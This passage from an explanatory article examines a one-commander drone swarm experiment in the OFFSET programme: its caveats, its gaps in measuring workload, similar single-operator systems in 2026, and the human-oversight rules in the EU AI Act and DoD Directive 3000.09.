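Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 mph, and some of the older ones began to fall. The commander couldn't recall the drones because the commander's display wasn't receiving data from them. Team members were asking for a recall, but it couldn't begin until the commander restored the link, about six minutes after the launch.

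One of the commanders later described feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. It would assign real and simulated vehicles to the same job, and at one point the commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. Once the group-level command became unreliable, the commander had to handle vehicles one by one again.

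### What the hundred-robot result leaves out

The vehicles counted in the title weren't all moving at once. On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, and many were disabled soon after launch. As many as 30 of the 103 were simulated. The team used 110 vehicles on 18 November, but two commanders shared the work.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so their results reflect extensive practice and don't show what a newly trained operator could do.

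They also had help from other people, who watched for danger in the field, ran the dispatcher, changed batteries and revived disabled drones. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so keeping all 81 drones available on 16 November in the air would have required a battery change about every 11 seconds. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. Its swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate operator commanded the swarm directly. In these results, "one person" means one person giving the swarm its orders.

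The workload estimates have large gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. They expected vision to be a main source of load, and a fixed average can't show when it peaked. The noise meter failed during every shift, and random values replaced the missing readings. The algorithm was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Some estimates could instead be too high, because stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort.

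The commanders' own ratings were lower, averaging 33 out of 100 compared with 47 for the algorithm. But an experimenter collected the commanders' ratings only about every ten minutes, and missed one during high workload on 17 November because of a distraction.

Adams and colleagues did not test situation awareness. No one asked the commanders how many vehicles they had lost or what the swarm would do next, so the study can't show how much they knew at any workload. It also didn't compare the setup with a different interface or a swarm without a commander. The missions' reported success is useful evidence that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't show how many problems the commander missed. Adams was more cautious in public, calling the work a first step towards getting more data, not a final solution, in a quote published in Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*.

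### Single-operator systems in late 2026

Companies and armed forces are now building products meant to let one person oversee several robots. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes as a system for drones to work together under a single operator.

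On 19 November 2026, the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme began in January with a competition for companies. Evaluators looked for software that let operators "task, manage and understand" different kinds of vehicle. A Navy SEAL involved in the work said the software would cut operators' workload and let them respond faster.

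Fighter pilots are starting with smaller numbers. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took control of one uncrewed YFQ-44A during a flight test in early October 2026. The pilot also had to fly the F-22.

To oversee any of these systems, an operator needs information about the future, and a demonstration of control doesn't show whether the system provides it. The OFFSET interface showed the planned route of any vehicle the commander pointed at and a diagram of the mission's later stages. These plans gave little indication of how many vehicles would survive or when the batteries would run out. The team had a simulator that could run whole missions, and used it beforehand to test and refine its plans. Running it during a mission, from the vehicles' current state, could have given the commander a forecast of the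 losses and battery changes that were so hard to track.

A buyer could ask Thales, Aeronautics and the Pentagon's suppliers how far ahead their displays forecast, how often those forecasts have been right, and what the operator sees when the radio link fails. The maximum number of drones one operator can oversee is less useful without those answers.

### What the rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 limits how many robots one person can oversee. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The Act doesn't cover swarms used exclusively for military purposes. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission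 proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The US directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with autonomous weapons. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Neither text requires a forecast of a swarm's behaviour, so an operator could have a stop button and an accurate status display, in line with both sets of rules, and still learn of a failure too late to prevent it.
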